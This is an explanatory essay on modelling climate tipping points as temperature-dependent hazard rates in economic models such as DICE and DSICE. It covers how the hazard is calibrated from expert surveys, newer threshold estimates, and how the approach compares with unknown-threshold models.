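# Climate tipping points as hazard-rate events in economic models: damage levels, risk aversion and optimal policy

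## Climate–economy models and the problem of tipping points

A climate tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, moves to a different state, often irreversibly. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would cross each threshold, and the full damage could take anywhere from decades to millennia to arrive. How economists represent tipping in their models affects the optimal carbon price they calculate. Some treat it as a random event that is more likely to begin in any given year as temperature rises. Once tipping begins, losses grow each year until they reach a permanent level.

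This approach combines standard models of gradual warming with an older theoretical literature on environmental catastrophes.

### How DICE works

An integrated assessment model (IAM) combines a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate, so that emissions, warming, damage and policy affect one another. The most widely used is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) set out the equations of the 2023 version in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

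Capital, labour and technology together produce world output. If Y stands for output before any effect of climate or climate policy, the amount left for people to use is

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) Y

where Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. A planner, an imaginary decision-maker acting for the whole world, divides Q between consumption now and investment in capital that will yield output later. Production emits CO2, and the planner also chooses what fraction of those emissions to avoid. The rest enters the carbon cycle and warms the planet after a delay, with 3 °C of eventual warming for a doubling of atmospheric CO2. Temperature then determines Ω, which closes the loop.

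Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that reaching net zero would have cost 11% of output in 2020, and that this cost will fall to 2.7% by 2100 as technology improves.

The damage function links temperature to Ω. In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming since preindustrial times, reaching 3.1% of output at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 percentage points come from published damage estimates, 0.5 from a judgmental allowance for omitted effects, and 1.0 from tipping points. DICE-2023 therefore includes tipping points as an average loss within a smooth damage curve.

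The planner chooses the path of saving and emission cuts that yields the highest welfare over several centuries. In the model, warming in 2100 is 3.6 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C on the planner's chosen path. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that the optimum lies well above 2 °C because their damage function has no kink there. Damages in the model rise smoothly with temperature, without a jump at any threshold.

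### The social cost of carbon and the optimal tax

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the value today of the harm that one more tonne of emissions causes. For a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus calculate an SCC of $50 on the optimal path and $66 under current policies, where the world grows hotter and an extra tonne does more harm.

The optimal carbon tax is the price on emissions that would lead firms and households to cut as much as the planner would. In the standard form of DICE, according to *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025), the planner cuts emissions in each period until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the damage from that tonne. A tax set at the SCC has the same effect, because emitters will avoid every tonne that costs less to avoid than the tax. The SCC and the optimal tax are therefore equal along the optimal path. Off that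 path, the actual carbon price can be far from the SCC. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that policies in 2022 amounted to a world average price of about $6 per tonne of CO2, roughly a tenth of the SCC under those policies. The optimal tax can also differ from the SCC when the planner must keep below a fixed temperature ceiling, because the tax then has to enforce the ceiling whatever the damage function implies.

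Units cause much confusion in this literature because some papers give prices per tonne of CO2 (tCO2) and others per tonne of carbon (tC). One tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so a price per tC is 3.67 times the equivalent price per tCO2. *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy* (Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, 2015) reports results per tC from DSICE, a stochastic version of DICE with yearly steps. Its optimal tax for 2005 without tipping is $36.7 per tC, or $10 per tCO2.

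That figure is low by later standards because it reflects the 2007 version of DICE. In 2022, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimated $185 per tCO2, when the US government was using $51. The proportional change that tipping points make to the price is more informative than the dollar amount.

### Discounting and the shape of utility

Much of the spread between SCC estimates comes from discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones. DICE discounts for two reasons.

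One is the pure rate of time preference, ρ, a yearly markdown on the wellbeing of later people simply because they live later. The other comes from the assumption that an extra dollar means less to the rich than to the poor. DICE expresses it through a utility function with a single curvature parameter, φ:

u(c) = c^(1−φ) / (1 − φ)

Here c is consumption per person, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−φ). With φ = 2, someone twice as rich gains only a quarter as much from that dollar. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, people in the future are richer and their losses count for less. Putting both reasons together gives the Ramsey formula for the discount rate, approximately

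r = ρ + φg

Lontzek and colleagues use ρ = 1.5% and φ = 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate r is 5.5%, and $100 of harm a century from now counts for less than 50 cents today, compared with $37 at a rate of 1%. The choice of rate therefore has a large effect on policy. When Barrage and Nordhaus impose constant discount rates on DICE-2023, the SCC for 2020 is $32 per tCO2 at 5%, $87 at 3% and $485 at 1%.

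Curvature also determines attitudes to risk. Suppose consumption will be either 90 or 110, with equal chances. A planner with φ = 2 would accept a certain 99 instead, giving up 1% of average consumption to avoid the gamble. Lontzek and colleagues therefore call φ the risk aversion parameter. Barrage and Nordhaus, whose model has no random events, say they do not use φ to represent risk aversion. Instead, they correct the discount rate for uncertain growth and for the riskiness of climate investments. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, interpret φ as aversion to inequality.

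Using one number, φ, for all these attitudes can lead a planner who minds risk less to choose a stricter climate policy. Nordhaus lowered φ from 2 to 1.45 in the 2013 version of DICE to match market interest rates, and Lontzek and colleagues identify this as a key reason why the optimal carbon tax rose. The lower φ reduced risk aversion, but it also meant less discounting of a richer future. Epstein–Zin preferences avoid this problem by setting risk aversion separately from the wish for smooth consumption.

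### What tipping does to a smooth damage function

The parts of the climate that might tip each have a feedback that keeps going once it has started. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface lighter and slows the sinking, so less salt arrives from the south, and the circulation weakens further. The Greenland ice sheet loses height as it melts, which exposes its surface to warmer air. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level that deepens inland, and once its edge retreats past the rim of that basin, the retreat can sustain itself. The Amazon rainforest generates part of its own rainfall, so losing enough trees could dry out the rest.

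A damage function like the one in DICE cannot reproduce this behaviour. Damage in a given year depends only on temperature in that year, so the loss reverses whenever the warming does. If the world in DICE-2023 warmed to 3 °C and then cooled to 2 °C, the yearly loss would fall from 3.1% of output to 1.4%, even though an ice sheet that had begun to collapse would go on collapsing.

A separate difficulty is that the date of a tipping event is unknown. Lontzek and colleagues attribute this to imprecise knowledge of the thresholds and to natural variability, which could tip a system at a range of times even if the threshold were known exactly. Adding a jump to the damage function at, say, 3 °C would make the damage abrupt, but the planner would then know the threshold and could stop warming just short of it. When the date is unknown, the planner has to act before the event without knowing whether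 it will come next year or never. An extra tonne of emissions then does harm that the smooth damage curve omits, because it raises the probability of an irreversible loss in each later year.

The simpler method can reasonably be defended, because the tipping component in DICE-2023 keeps the average loss in the calculation, and Barrage and Nordhaus argue that extra detail adds little for many purposes. But they acknowledge that their quadratic curve does not reflect concerns about threshold damages and that the evidence behind it is very thin beyond 4 °C.

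Other economists have tried to represent tipping with a steeper damage curve. Lontzek and colleagues tested this by doubling and then tripling the exponent of the damage function in DICE. The resulting extra carbon tax grew faster than the ordinary DICE tax, whereas the extra tax from a random tipping event grew at only about half the ordinary rate. This is probably because a steeper curve puts most of the additional harm in the hot, distant future, while a tipping event could begin within a few decades. The test covers only two steeper curves, and a different one might come closer to the right tax path, though it still could not make the damage permanent.

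### Catastrophe models before 1999

Economists had a way of handling such events well before they applied it to DICE. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, was thinking about radioactive waste and the ozone layer, where pollution might do little harm up to some unknown level and enormous harm beyond it. Her catastrophe reduces consumption to zero. Pollution has no other effect in the basic model, so society maximises the discounted sum of

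(probability of no catastrophe, given the stock of pollution) × (utility of consumption)

Cropper's pollution model could have several long-run equilibria or none, whereas standard pollution models of the time usually had one. Once pollution passes the most likely critical level, each further increase adds less to the risk of catastrophe than the one before, and a society that starts out heavily polluted may find that cleaning up is not worth the cost. The catastrophe in this model is temporary because the stock of pollution can shrink again. Cropper treated permanent loss in a companion model of a resource that runs out.

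Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, treated the environmental catastrophe as irreversible and assumed that its risk never falls as pollution rises. They simplified the mathematics by tracking the probability that the catastrophe has not yet happened alongside the pollution stock. This probability shrinks predictably over time, so the random problem becomes a deterministic one.

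In Tsur and Zemel's *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), the critical pollution level is instead fixed but unknown. As long as no tipping event has occurred, the critical level must lie above the current level, so a society that stops adding to its pollution faces no further risk. In their solution, holding pollution constant is optimal across a range of levels.

These papers were theoretical. Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk (1998) were among the first to put the idea into a numerical climate model, in *Optimal Climate Policy under the Possibility of a Catastrophe*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1999. They kept ordinary gradual damage and added a hazard rate, the probability per year that the catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. They calibrated it to a 4.8% chance of catastrophe by 2090 if the world did nothing about emissions. This was the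 average answer in a survey of experts by Nordhaus, but the experts disagreed widely. According to Lontzek and colleagues, the natural scientists averaged 12.3% and the economists from outside the environmental field averaged 0.4%.

Gjerde and colleagues concluded that the possibility of catastrophe is a major argument for cutting emissions even if gradual warming does no damage. In their theory, the risk of catastrophe justifies stricter policy only when warming raises the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate, which emissions cannot influence, works like an addition to the discount rate. The planner gives less weight to a future that catastrophe may disrupt, and so emits more.

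Gjerde and colleagues modelled the catastrophe crudely. It strikes all at once, reducing utility to zero in some runs and to its 1990 level in others. Lontzek and colleagues object that a return to the 1990 level is a small loss if it happens early and a vast one if it happens after two centuries of growth. Zero utility is also poorly defined. Gjerde and colleagues acknowledge that under the logarithmic utility function they use, utility is negative below a certain level of consumption, so a catastrophe that sets it to zero could count as an improvement.

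### Four choices for the modeller

DSICE avoids these problems by subtracting the loss from output, as a percentage, and letting it accumulate after the trigger, the moment when the tipping process starts. Anyone building a model of this kind has to make four choices:

- the hazard rate, and how it responds to temperature;
- the final damage level, which is the permanent share of world output lost once tipping is complete;
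- the tipping duration, the number of years from the trigger to that final level;
- the planner's preferences about time and risk.

The table compares the choices in the 1998 model with the default settings of DSICE in 2015.

| Choice | Gjerde and colleagues | Lontzek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | Zero at the 1990 temperature, then rising more than proportionally with warming | Rises by 0.25 percentage points for each degree above a floor |
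| Final damage level | Utility falls to zero or to its 1990 level | 10% of world output (2.5% to 20% in other runs) |
| Tipping duration | None; the full loss is immediate | 50 years (5 to 500 in other runs) |
| Preferences | φ = 1, ρ = 3% a year | φ = 2, ρ = 1.5% a year |

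## The yearly chance of tipping as a function of temperature

The hazard rate covers a single year, whereas a cumulative probability is the chance that tipping starts at any time before a given date. Even a hazard rate of 0.5% a year adds up to a cumulative probability of 63% over two centuries. Climate scientists usually express their views as cumulative probabilities, such as a 40% chance by 2200, but a model with yearly steps needs hazard rates. Modellers therefore have to convert cumulative probabilities into hazard rates, which involves several choices that affect the result.

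### The hazard formula in DSICE

In DSICE, Lontzek and colleagues set the probability of a trigger in a given year at

p = 1 − exp(−b · max(0, T − 1))

where T is the global surface temperature in °C above its 1900 level and b is the hazard factor, with a default value of 0.0025. The "max" term makes the hazard zero as long as T is at or below a floor of 1 °C. Above the floor, each further degree adds b to the exponent. When the exponent is small, p is almost equal to it, so the hazard rate rises in nearly a straight line, by about 0.25 percentage points per degree. The exponential keeps p below 1 however hot the planet becomes.

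If T stays at 3 °C, the exponent is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year. The chance of no trigger in 50 years is then exp(−0.005 × 50), or 78%, so the chance that tipping starts in that time is 22%. Within a century it is 39%.

If the temperature varies, the exponents for the separate years add up:

probability of a trigger by a given date = 1 − exp(−b × D)

Here D is the number of degrees above the floor, summed over all years up to that date and measured in degree-years. Fifty years at 3 °C and a hundred years at 2 °C both give 100 degree-years and a 22% chance of tipping. An extra tenth of a degree of warming that lasts a century adds 10 degree-years, which lowers the chance of reaching the end of that century without a trigger by about 2.5%. An extra tonne of emissions raises the risk of tipping in the same way, but by far less.

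Two states, "not tipped" and "tipped", are enough to describe the trigger. The probabilities of moving between them from one year to the next form a transition matrix:

| | Not tipped next year | Tipped next year |
|---|---|---|
| **Not tipped this year** | 1 − p | p |
| **Tipped this year** | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the bottom row represents the assumption that tipping is irreversible, so the process would continue after the trigger even if the planet cooled to below the floor. Cooling before the trigger lowers p, which depends only on the current temperature. A planner who has spent a century at 3 °C without tipping therefore has no more reason to think 3 °C is safe than at the start. This is not true in models with a fixed but unknown threshold.

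Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, use the same formula, with the floor as an adjustable parameter. In both papers, a single event represents all the candidate tipping events. Lontzek and colleagues define it as the first of five possible events to occur, and nothing else can tip after it.

### The expert survey behind the default value

Nobody can estimate b from historical records, because they contain no example of these systems tipping under human-caused warming. Lontzek and colleagues took b from a survey by Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), published in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. Of the 52 scientists who completed the survey's interactive computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006, 43 gave probabilities and nine declined.

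The main events were reorganisation of the Atlantic circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift of the Pacific towards lasting El Niño conditions. Kriegler and colleagues defined each event by its end state. For example, Greenland had to become largely ice-free, and the Amazon had to lose at least half of its rainforest. The experts then judged the chance of triggering each event by 2200, which meant starting the transition or making it inevitable. The transition did not have to be complete by then, since an ice sheet can take much longer than two centuries to melt.

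The experts answered for three temperature corridors, which are bands of possible warming paths between 2000 and 2200. The low corridor stays below 2 °C of warming relative to 2000, the medium one ends between 2 and 4 °C, and the high one ends above 4 °C.

Because knowledge was so poor, each expert gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Kriegler and colleagues explain these as betting prices for a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. The lower probability is the most the expert would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the expert would sell one. Someone with no idea at all would answer 0 and 1. A third of the intervals were at least 0.5 wide.

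Kriegler and colleagues averaged the answers of the experts who knew each system best. They allowed for the experts' views on how one event would affect another, and calculated bounds on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. With equal weight on each expert, the lower bound was 10% in the low corridor, 36% in the medium and 69% in the high. When they chose the weights that made the bound as low as possible, it fell to 0%, 16% and 56%. The upper bounds, which they called uninformative, were close to 100% in nearly every case.

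The scientists volunteered for the survey, so it may have attracted those who worried most about tipping. Asking about a specific disaster can also make people take it more seriously. Kriegler and colleagues reply that experts who had doubts could set the lower bound of their probability range at zero, and did so in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high.

### From probability intervals to one hazard factor

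Lontzek and colleagues turned these intervals into a value of b in five steps.

1. They fitted smooth curves to the bottom, middle and top of each corridor, which gave nine temperature paths. The default calibration uses the middle of the medium corridor, with about 3 °C of warming between 2000 and 2200.
2. They assumed that the hazard above the floor is b(T − 1).
3. They added up this hazard along the path to obtain the cumulative hazard H. The probability of a trigger by 2200 is then 1 − exp(−H).
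4. They took 37% to 100% as the experts' range for the medium corridor and cut the top of it down to 90.55%. They matched 37% with 2 °C of warming, 90.55% with 4 °C, and the midpoint, 63.78%, with 3 °C.
5. They solved for the b that produces this probability.

A 63.78% chance of tipping requires H to be −ln(1 − 0.6378), or about 1.02. At b = 0.0025, that is roughly 400 degree-years, the equivalent of averaging 2 °C above the floor for two centuries.

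Applying the same procedure to all nine paths gave the hazard factors below, with each path's warming between 2000 and 2200 in brackets.

| Corridor | Optimistic expert | Average expert | Pessimistic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0010 (0.56 °C) | 0.0030 (1.21 °C) | 0.0053 (1.87 °C) |
| Medium | 0.0018 (1.89 °C) | 0.0025 (2.95 °C) | 0.0041 (4.00 °C) |
| High | 0.0025 (4.04 °C) | 0.0025 (6.14 °C) | 0.0033 (8.25 °C) |

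The main text of the paper measures warming from 2000, while the supplement, which contains the equations, measures T from 1900. The floor of 1 °C cannot be relative to 2000, because the coolest path in the table ends only 0.56 °C above the 2000 level. With a floor 1 °C above that level, this path would have no chance of tipping for any value of b. Measured from 1900, temperature in the model starts at 0.73 °C in 2005, and the hazard rate stays at zero until temperature reaches 1 °C. The rate is 0.25% a year at 2 °C and 0.5% at 3 °C. The main text gives the same rates for 1 °C and 2 °C of warming, which matches the formula only if that warming is counted from the 1 °C floor.

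Lontzek and colleagues then simulated the planner's optimal policy 10,000 times. Tipping started by 2050 in about 2.5% of the runs, by 2100 in 13.5% and by 2200 in 48%. In the earliest case, it started in 2022. The figure for 2200 is lower than 63.78% because the optimal path runs through the cooler part of the medium corridor. Lontzek and colleagues note that these results agree well with the survey, but this agreement is weak evidence for the model because they derived b from the same survey. The percentages assume that the world follows the optimal policy and would be higher on a hotter path.

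### How much depends on the midpoint

The 63.78% figure is the midpoint between a lower bound and a trimmed upper bound, and no expert gave it as an estimate. Kriegler and colleagues considered the survey's upper bound uninformative.

Lontzek and colleagues had to trim the range somewhat, because a probability of 100% would require an infinite hazard. The trimming hardly affects the default, since without it the midpoint would be 68.5% and b would be about 0.0028. The pessimistic value is much more sensitive. If they had cut the range at 99% instead of 90.55%, the pessimistic factor for the medium corridor would be about 0.008, nearly twice the published figure.

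The choice of lower bound affects the default more. Lontzek and colleagues did not use the 16% bound, which they say comes from weighting experts by their expertise. Kriegler and colleagues describe it as the lowest value that a wide range of possible weights could produce, so leaving it out of a central estimate is defensible. Using it would have lowered the midpoint to 53% and b to about 0.0019. Using only the equal-weight lower bound, on the same temperature path, would give a b of about 0.0011, less than half the default.

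The paper's sensitivity tests use only two hazard factors, 0.0025 and 0.0045. They show what happens if tipping is more likely than the default implies, but they don't cover the calibration's optimistic values, 0.001 and 0.0018.

### Why the hazard rises in a straight line

Lontzek and colleagues accept that the hazard could have another shape. They defend the straight line by noting that the average expert's factor b, shown in the average column of the table, is almost the same in all three corridors. If the true hazard curved upwards, a straight line would need a larger b to match the answers for hotter corridors.

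The outer columns do not fit a straight line. The optimistic factor rises from 0.001 to 0.0025 as the corridors get hotter, as it would if the hazard were convex, meaning that it accelerates with warming. The pessimistic factor falls from 0.0053 to 0.0033, so the straight line comes from averaging two opposite curves. The ceiling on probabilities may explain much of the pessimistic curve, since an expert whose upper probability is already close to 100% for medium warming cannot go much higher for extreme warming. The lower bounds are not limited in this way, and they suggest a convex hazard.

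Other modellers have used a convex hazard rate. In the model by Gjerde and colleagues, the hazard rises with warming to the power of 1.5. The table compares the default hazard rate in DSICE with two illustrative convex alternatives that have the same floor and the same rate at 3 °C.

| Temperature above 1900 | Linear | Power of 1.5 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
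| 2 °C | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| 3 °C | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 4 °C | 0.75% | 0.91% | 1.12% |

Policy depends on how much the hazard falls when the planner avoids some warming. Staying at 3 °C instead of 4 °C cuts the yearly chance of tipping by 0.25 percentage points in the linear case and by 0.62 in the quadratic one. Staying at 1.5 °C instead of 2 °C cuts it by 0.12 points in the linear case and 0.09 in the quadratic one. Compared with a linear hazard, a convex one thus strengthens the case against extreme warming but weakens the case for the most ambitious temperature targets. It also moves much of the risk into later, hotter decades, where discounting reduces its weight.

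A very steep hazard curve behaves almost like a known threshold. Lontzek and colleagues discuss a 2009 model by Kosugi in which the hazard could rise with the 12th power of temperature. With the model's highest assumed probability, this made catastrophe certain at about 3 °C, early in the 21st century. That risk is far higher than anything the experts suggested.

### The older Nordhaus survey

Before 2009, many modellers relied on a survey that Nordhaus published in 1994, and Gjerde and colleagues took their 4.8% figure from it. According to Lontzek and colleagues, Nordhaus asked 19 economists and natural scientists for the probability of a permanent 25% loss of world income under three warming scenarios.

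Nordhaus's respondents had to judge the climate and the economy together, whereas Kriegler and colleagues asked experts only about the physical event. An expert who was sure that an ice sheet would collapse could still give Nordhaus a low probability if they expected a smaller loss of income. A modeller who uses the probabilities from Kriegler and colleagues has to find the economic damage elsewhere, so DSICE takes its hazard rate from one source and its final damage level from another.

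The answers also imply very different hazards. If temperature rises steadily from 1 °C to 3 °C over a century, a 4.8% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard factor of about 0.0005, a fifth of the DSICE default. The comparison is rough, but much of the gap probably arises because the DSICE default covers any major tipping event, while the 4.8% covers only one that costs a quarter of world income.

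Lontzek and colleagues point out that a 2000 book by Nordhaus and Boyer gave the survey's average answer for 3 °C by 2090 as 0.6% instead of 4.8%, and then doubled it because concern about the Atlantic circulation had grown. The resulting 1.2% became the default in Kosugi's model.

One finding from the Nordhaus survey is hard to reconcile with the DSICE formula. Respondents' average probability of catastrophe was 12.1% for 6 °C of warming by 2175, and 17.5% for the same warming by 2090. In DSICE, the slower path would have a higher chance of tipping by its end date, because it spends many more years above the temperature floor. The respondents apparently believed that the speed of warming matters as well as the temperature.

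### Newer estimates of what will tip

Kriegler and colleagues warned that their results reflected expert views at the time of the survey. Since then, scientists have repeatedly lowered their estimates of the temperatures at which tipping begins. The main reference is now a 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, who used more than 300 sources to estimate thresholds for 16 parts of the climate system. Most of the estimated thresholds lie between 1 and 5 °C above preindustrial levels, and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets face a moderate risk of tipping between 1.5 and 2 °C.

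Deutloff, Held and Lenton (2025) used these thresholds to update the survey in *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies*. They ran a simple climate model 5,000 times with different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and drew a threshold for each system at random from its estimated range. Their most cautious method counts a system as triggered only if the average temperature between 2400 and 2500 exceeds its threshold. The table shows the results for a scenario close to current policies, with median warming of 2.8 °C in 2100. The older figures are averages for the medium corridor that Cai, Lenton and Lontzek derived from the Kriegler survey.

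| System | From the Kriegler survey | Deutloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 22% | 39% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 96% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 44% |

The DSICE default looks low beside the older column's estimates for individual systems, even allowing for dependence between events. If the four events were independent, the chance of at least one occurring by 2200 would be 87%, well above 63.78%, and b would have to be about 0.005. The experts did not regard the events as independent, and the true figure would be lower if tipping events tend to occur together.

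The two columns cover different periods, so the newer one may not justify the much larger increase it appears to support. Kriegler's experts considered tipping by 2200, whereas Deutloff and colleagues checked whether temperature would settle above a threshold in the long run. If the chance of tipping by 2200 were 96%, the calibration by Lontzek and colleagues would give a hazard factor of about 0.008, three times the default. But at a constant 3 °C, the default DSICE formula gives a 92% chance of tipping within 500 years, which is not far from the new figures for the ice sheets. A threshold temperature shows whether a system will eventually tip, but a yearly hazard also depends on how soon the process starts after the planet crosses the threshold, which Deutloff and colleagues consider too uncertain to estimate.

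They nevertheless believe that most of the increase reflects new science, above all observations of ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica. Several glaciers in West Antarctica may already have passed a tipping point. However, part of the 96% is an artefact of the probability curve they fitted to the West Antarctic threshold. The curve's 95th percentile is 2.3 °C, compared with 3 °C in the 2022 review, so their model triggers the collapse somewhat too easily.

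The newest assessments also cast doubt on a floor of 1 °C. *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks*, a summary by the Norwegian research centre CICERO, puts current warming at about 1.4 °C, where the default formula gives a hazard of only 0.1% a year. Yet the review it summarises, which builds on the 2025 Global Tipping Points Report, estimates that warm-water coral reefs tip at 1.2 °C (range 1 to 1.5 °C) and are passing that point now. Reefs were not among the five events in the survey, so this does not directly contradict the calibration, but it does mean that what counts as "the first tipping event" depends heavily on which systems the modeller includes. The review finds that up to eight systems could reach their tipping points below 2 °C.

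The same review finds that the risk of tipping depends on how long the temperature stays above a threshold, as well as on how high it peaks. Reefs respond quickly and would probably tip during a short overshoot, while ice sheets could survive one. The DSICE formula captures part of this, because its risk builds up with each year above the floor. Twenty years at 1.5 °C add a 2.5% chance of tipping, and a century adds 12%. But the formula assumes that risk builds up at the same rate for every system.

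### The Atlantic circulation

Experts have long disagreed most about the Atlantic circulation. Zickfeld and Levermann (2007) reported on interviews with 12 scientists. Given 4 °C of warming by 2100, eight put the chance of triggering a collapse clearly above zero, and three of those put it above 40%.

Research on climate models has since produced new arguments for both sides. A study in *Nature*, summarised by the website Human Progress, tested 34 models under extreme conditions, such as four times the normal concentration of CO2. The circulation slowed by between 20% and 80% this century but did not collapse completely in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also considers a collapse before 2100 unlikely, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. However, Deutloff and colleagues cite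 research suggesting that the circulation is unrealistically stable in many climate models, which is one reason their estimate is higher than the survey's.

*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 specialists who met in June 2026 broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken, but disagreed on whether it can tip under realistic warming. They considered the evidence for total collapses in the distant past less robust than scientists once thought. They also agreed that statistical early-warning signals, which some researchers have used to argue that a collapse is near, are not yet reliable enough for the real ocean. Direct measurements go back only about 20 years, too short a period to separate the effect of global warming from natural swings. A modeller could therefore find scientific support for either a near-zero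 or a substantial Atlantic hazard this century.

A deeper problem for the formula is that the threshold may depend on the speed of warming. The current estimate of the Atlantic circulation's threshold is 4.0 °C, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) argues that a single threshold temperature may not be meaningful. In the paper's climate model, the circulation remained stable up to 5.5 °C of warming when CO2 rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2 °C when CO2 rose faster. The faster rate was 2.5 parts per million a year, comparable to the current rate, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse* (2026). Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust along with the surface, which counteracts the feedbacks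 that would otherwise shut the circulation down.

These results come from one climate model and may not hold in others. If they are right, the hazard rate for the Atlantic circulation should not depend on temperature alone. At 2 °C, the DSICE formula gives a 0.25% yearly chance of tipping whether the warming took 50 years or 500. If the hazard also rose with the speed of warming, the case for early emission cuts would be stronger, because slower warming would reduce the risk even if the final temperature stayed the same.

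Castelnuovo and colleagues built such a hazard into an economic model in 2003 and calibrated it to Nordhaus's 4.8%. They admitted that their numbers had weak scientific foundations. Lontzek and colleagues found that the model mistakenly used a figure of less than 0.1% for the risk of catastrophe between 2010 and 2020. The source had given that figure for a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet over the next two centuries.

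## A hazard rate or an unknown threshold

In the DSICE formula, the yearly chance of tipping depends on the current temperature, so the danger lasts as long as the planet stays warm. The main rival approach assumes that a system tips at a fixed temperature, which the planner does not know. The danger then comes from reaching new temperature highs, and it ends when warming ends. A model of each kind can give the same chance of tipping by 2100 but different answers about whether it is safe to stop at 2 °C and whether cooling down afterwards helps.

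### How a threshold becomes a hazard

Tsur and Zemel analyzed an unknown threshold theoretically. In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Lemoine and Traeger put one into a numerical model that builds on DICE. Their earlier version of the paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), sets out the equations and results in detail.

Lemoine and Traeger's planner starts with a prior belief that the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest so far and 4.27 °C above the 1900 level. In 2005, when warming was 0.73 °C, the expected threshold was therefore 2.5 °C. They chose this figure partly because it fits the political goal of staying below 2 °C, so the prior is less closely tied to expert opinion than the hazard factor in DSICE.

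If temperature rises from T to T′ in a year, the chance of crossing the threshold in that year is

h = (T′ − T) / (4.27 − T)

The numerator is the range of new temperatures the world enters during the year, and the denominator is the whole range it has not yet reached. If temperature stays constant or falls, h is zero.

The planner learns from each new temperature. If the world reaches 2 °C without tipping, the threshold must lie above 2 °C, and its expected value rises to 3.1 °C. But further warming also becomes riskier, because the same total probability covers a narrower range. The chance that a further 0.1 °C causes tipping is 3.1% at 1 °C, 4.4% at 2 °C and 7.9% at 3 °C. The DSICE planner, by contrast, learns nothing from avoiding tipping at a given temperature.

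### Two kinds of tipping and their effect on peak warming

Tipping subtracts a share of output in DSICE, whereas in Lemoine and Traeger's model it changes the climate. In one version of their model, tipping raises climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C. In the other, it weakens the carbon sinks (the oceans, soils and forests that absorb CO2) by 25%, 50% or 75%. The extra warming causes economic losses through the ordinary damage function, and the planner can limit these losses by changing policy after the event.

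Lemoine and Traeger solve the model backwards. They work out the highest welfare that the planner can achieve after tipping, V₁, and use it to calculate welfare before tipping, V₀:

V₀ = utility this year + discount factor × [(1 − h) × next year's V₀ + h × next year's V₁]

The risk of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by up to 45% in the near term. Most of this increase arises because today's emissions raise h, and so the chance of crossing the threshold in later years. Extra emissions may also do more harm in a tipped world than in an untipped one, but the difference is insignificant.

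If tipping were impossible, optimal warming would peak at 3.3 °C in 2187. The risk of a tipping point that raises climate sensitivity lowers the peak to 3.0 °C in the mildest case and 2.8 °C in the most severe. The risk of one that weakens carbon sinks lowers it to 3.2 °C and 3.0 °C. These paths assume that the world happens not to cross the threshold. Under the 2005 prior, the chance of crossing it is 73% at 3.3 °C of warming and still 58% at 2.8 °C, the lowest of these peaks.

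The two kinds of tipping affect policy differently because they leave the planner with different options afterwards. If climate sensitivity jumps while the CO2 concentration is still low, steep emission cuts can prevent much of the extra warming, but the same jump at a high concentration is far more costly. Weaker carbon sinks are costly even at a low concentration, because land and ocean may release carbon for a time whatever the planner does.

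### A century at 2 °C

Suppose that temperature rises steadily from 1 °C to 2 °C over 50 years and then stays there. The table gives the chance of tipping during each stage of this path and three possible continuations, under the default DSICE formula and under the Lemoine–Traeger prior. Each figure assumes that the system has not tipped before that stage.

| Stage | Hazard rate | Unknown threshold |
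|---|---|---|
| Rise from 1 °C to 2 °C over 50 years | 6% | 31% |
| First century at 2 °C | 22% | 0% |
| Then a second century at 2 °C | 22% | 0% |
| Or cooling to 1.5 °C and a century there | 12% | 0% |
| Or a rise from 2 °C to 2.5 °C over 25 years | 8% | 22% |

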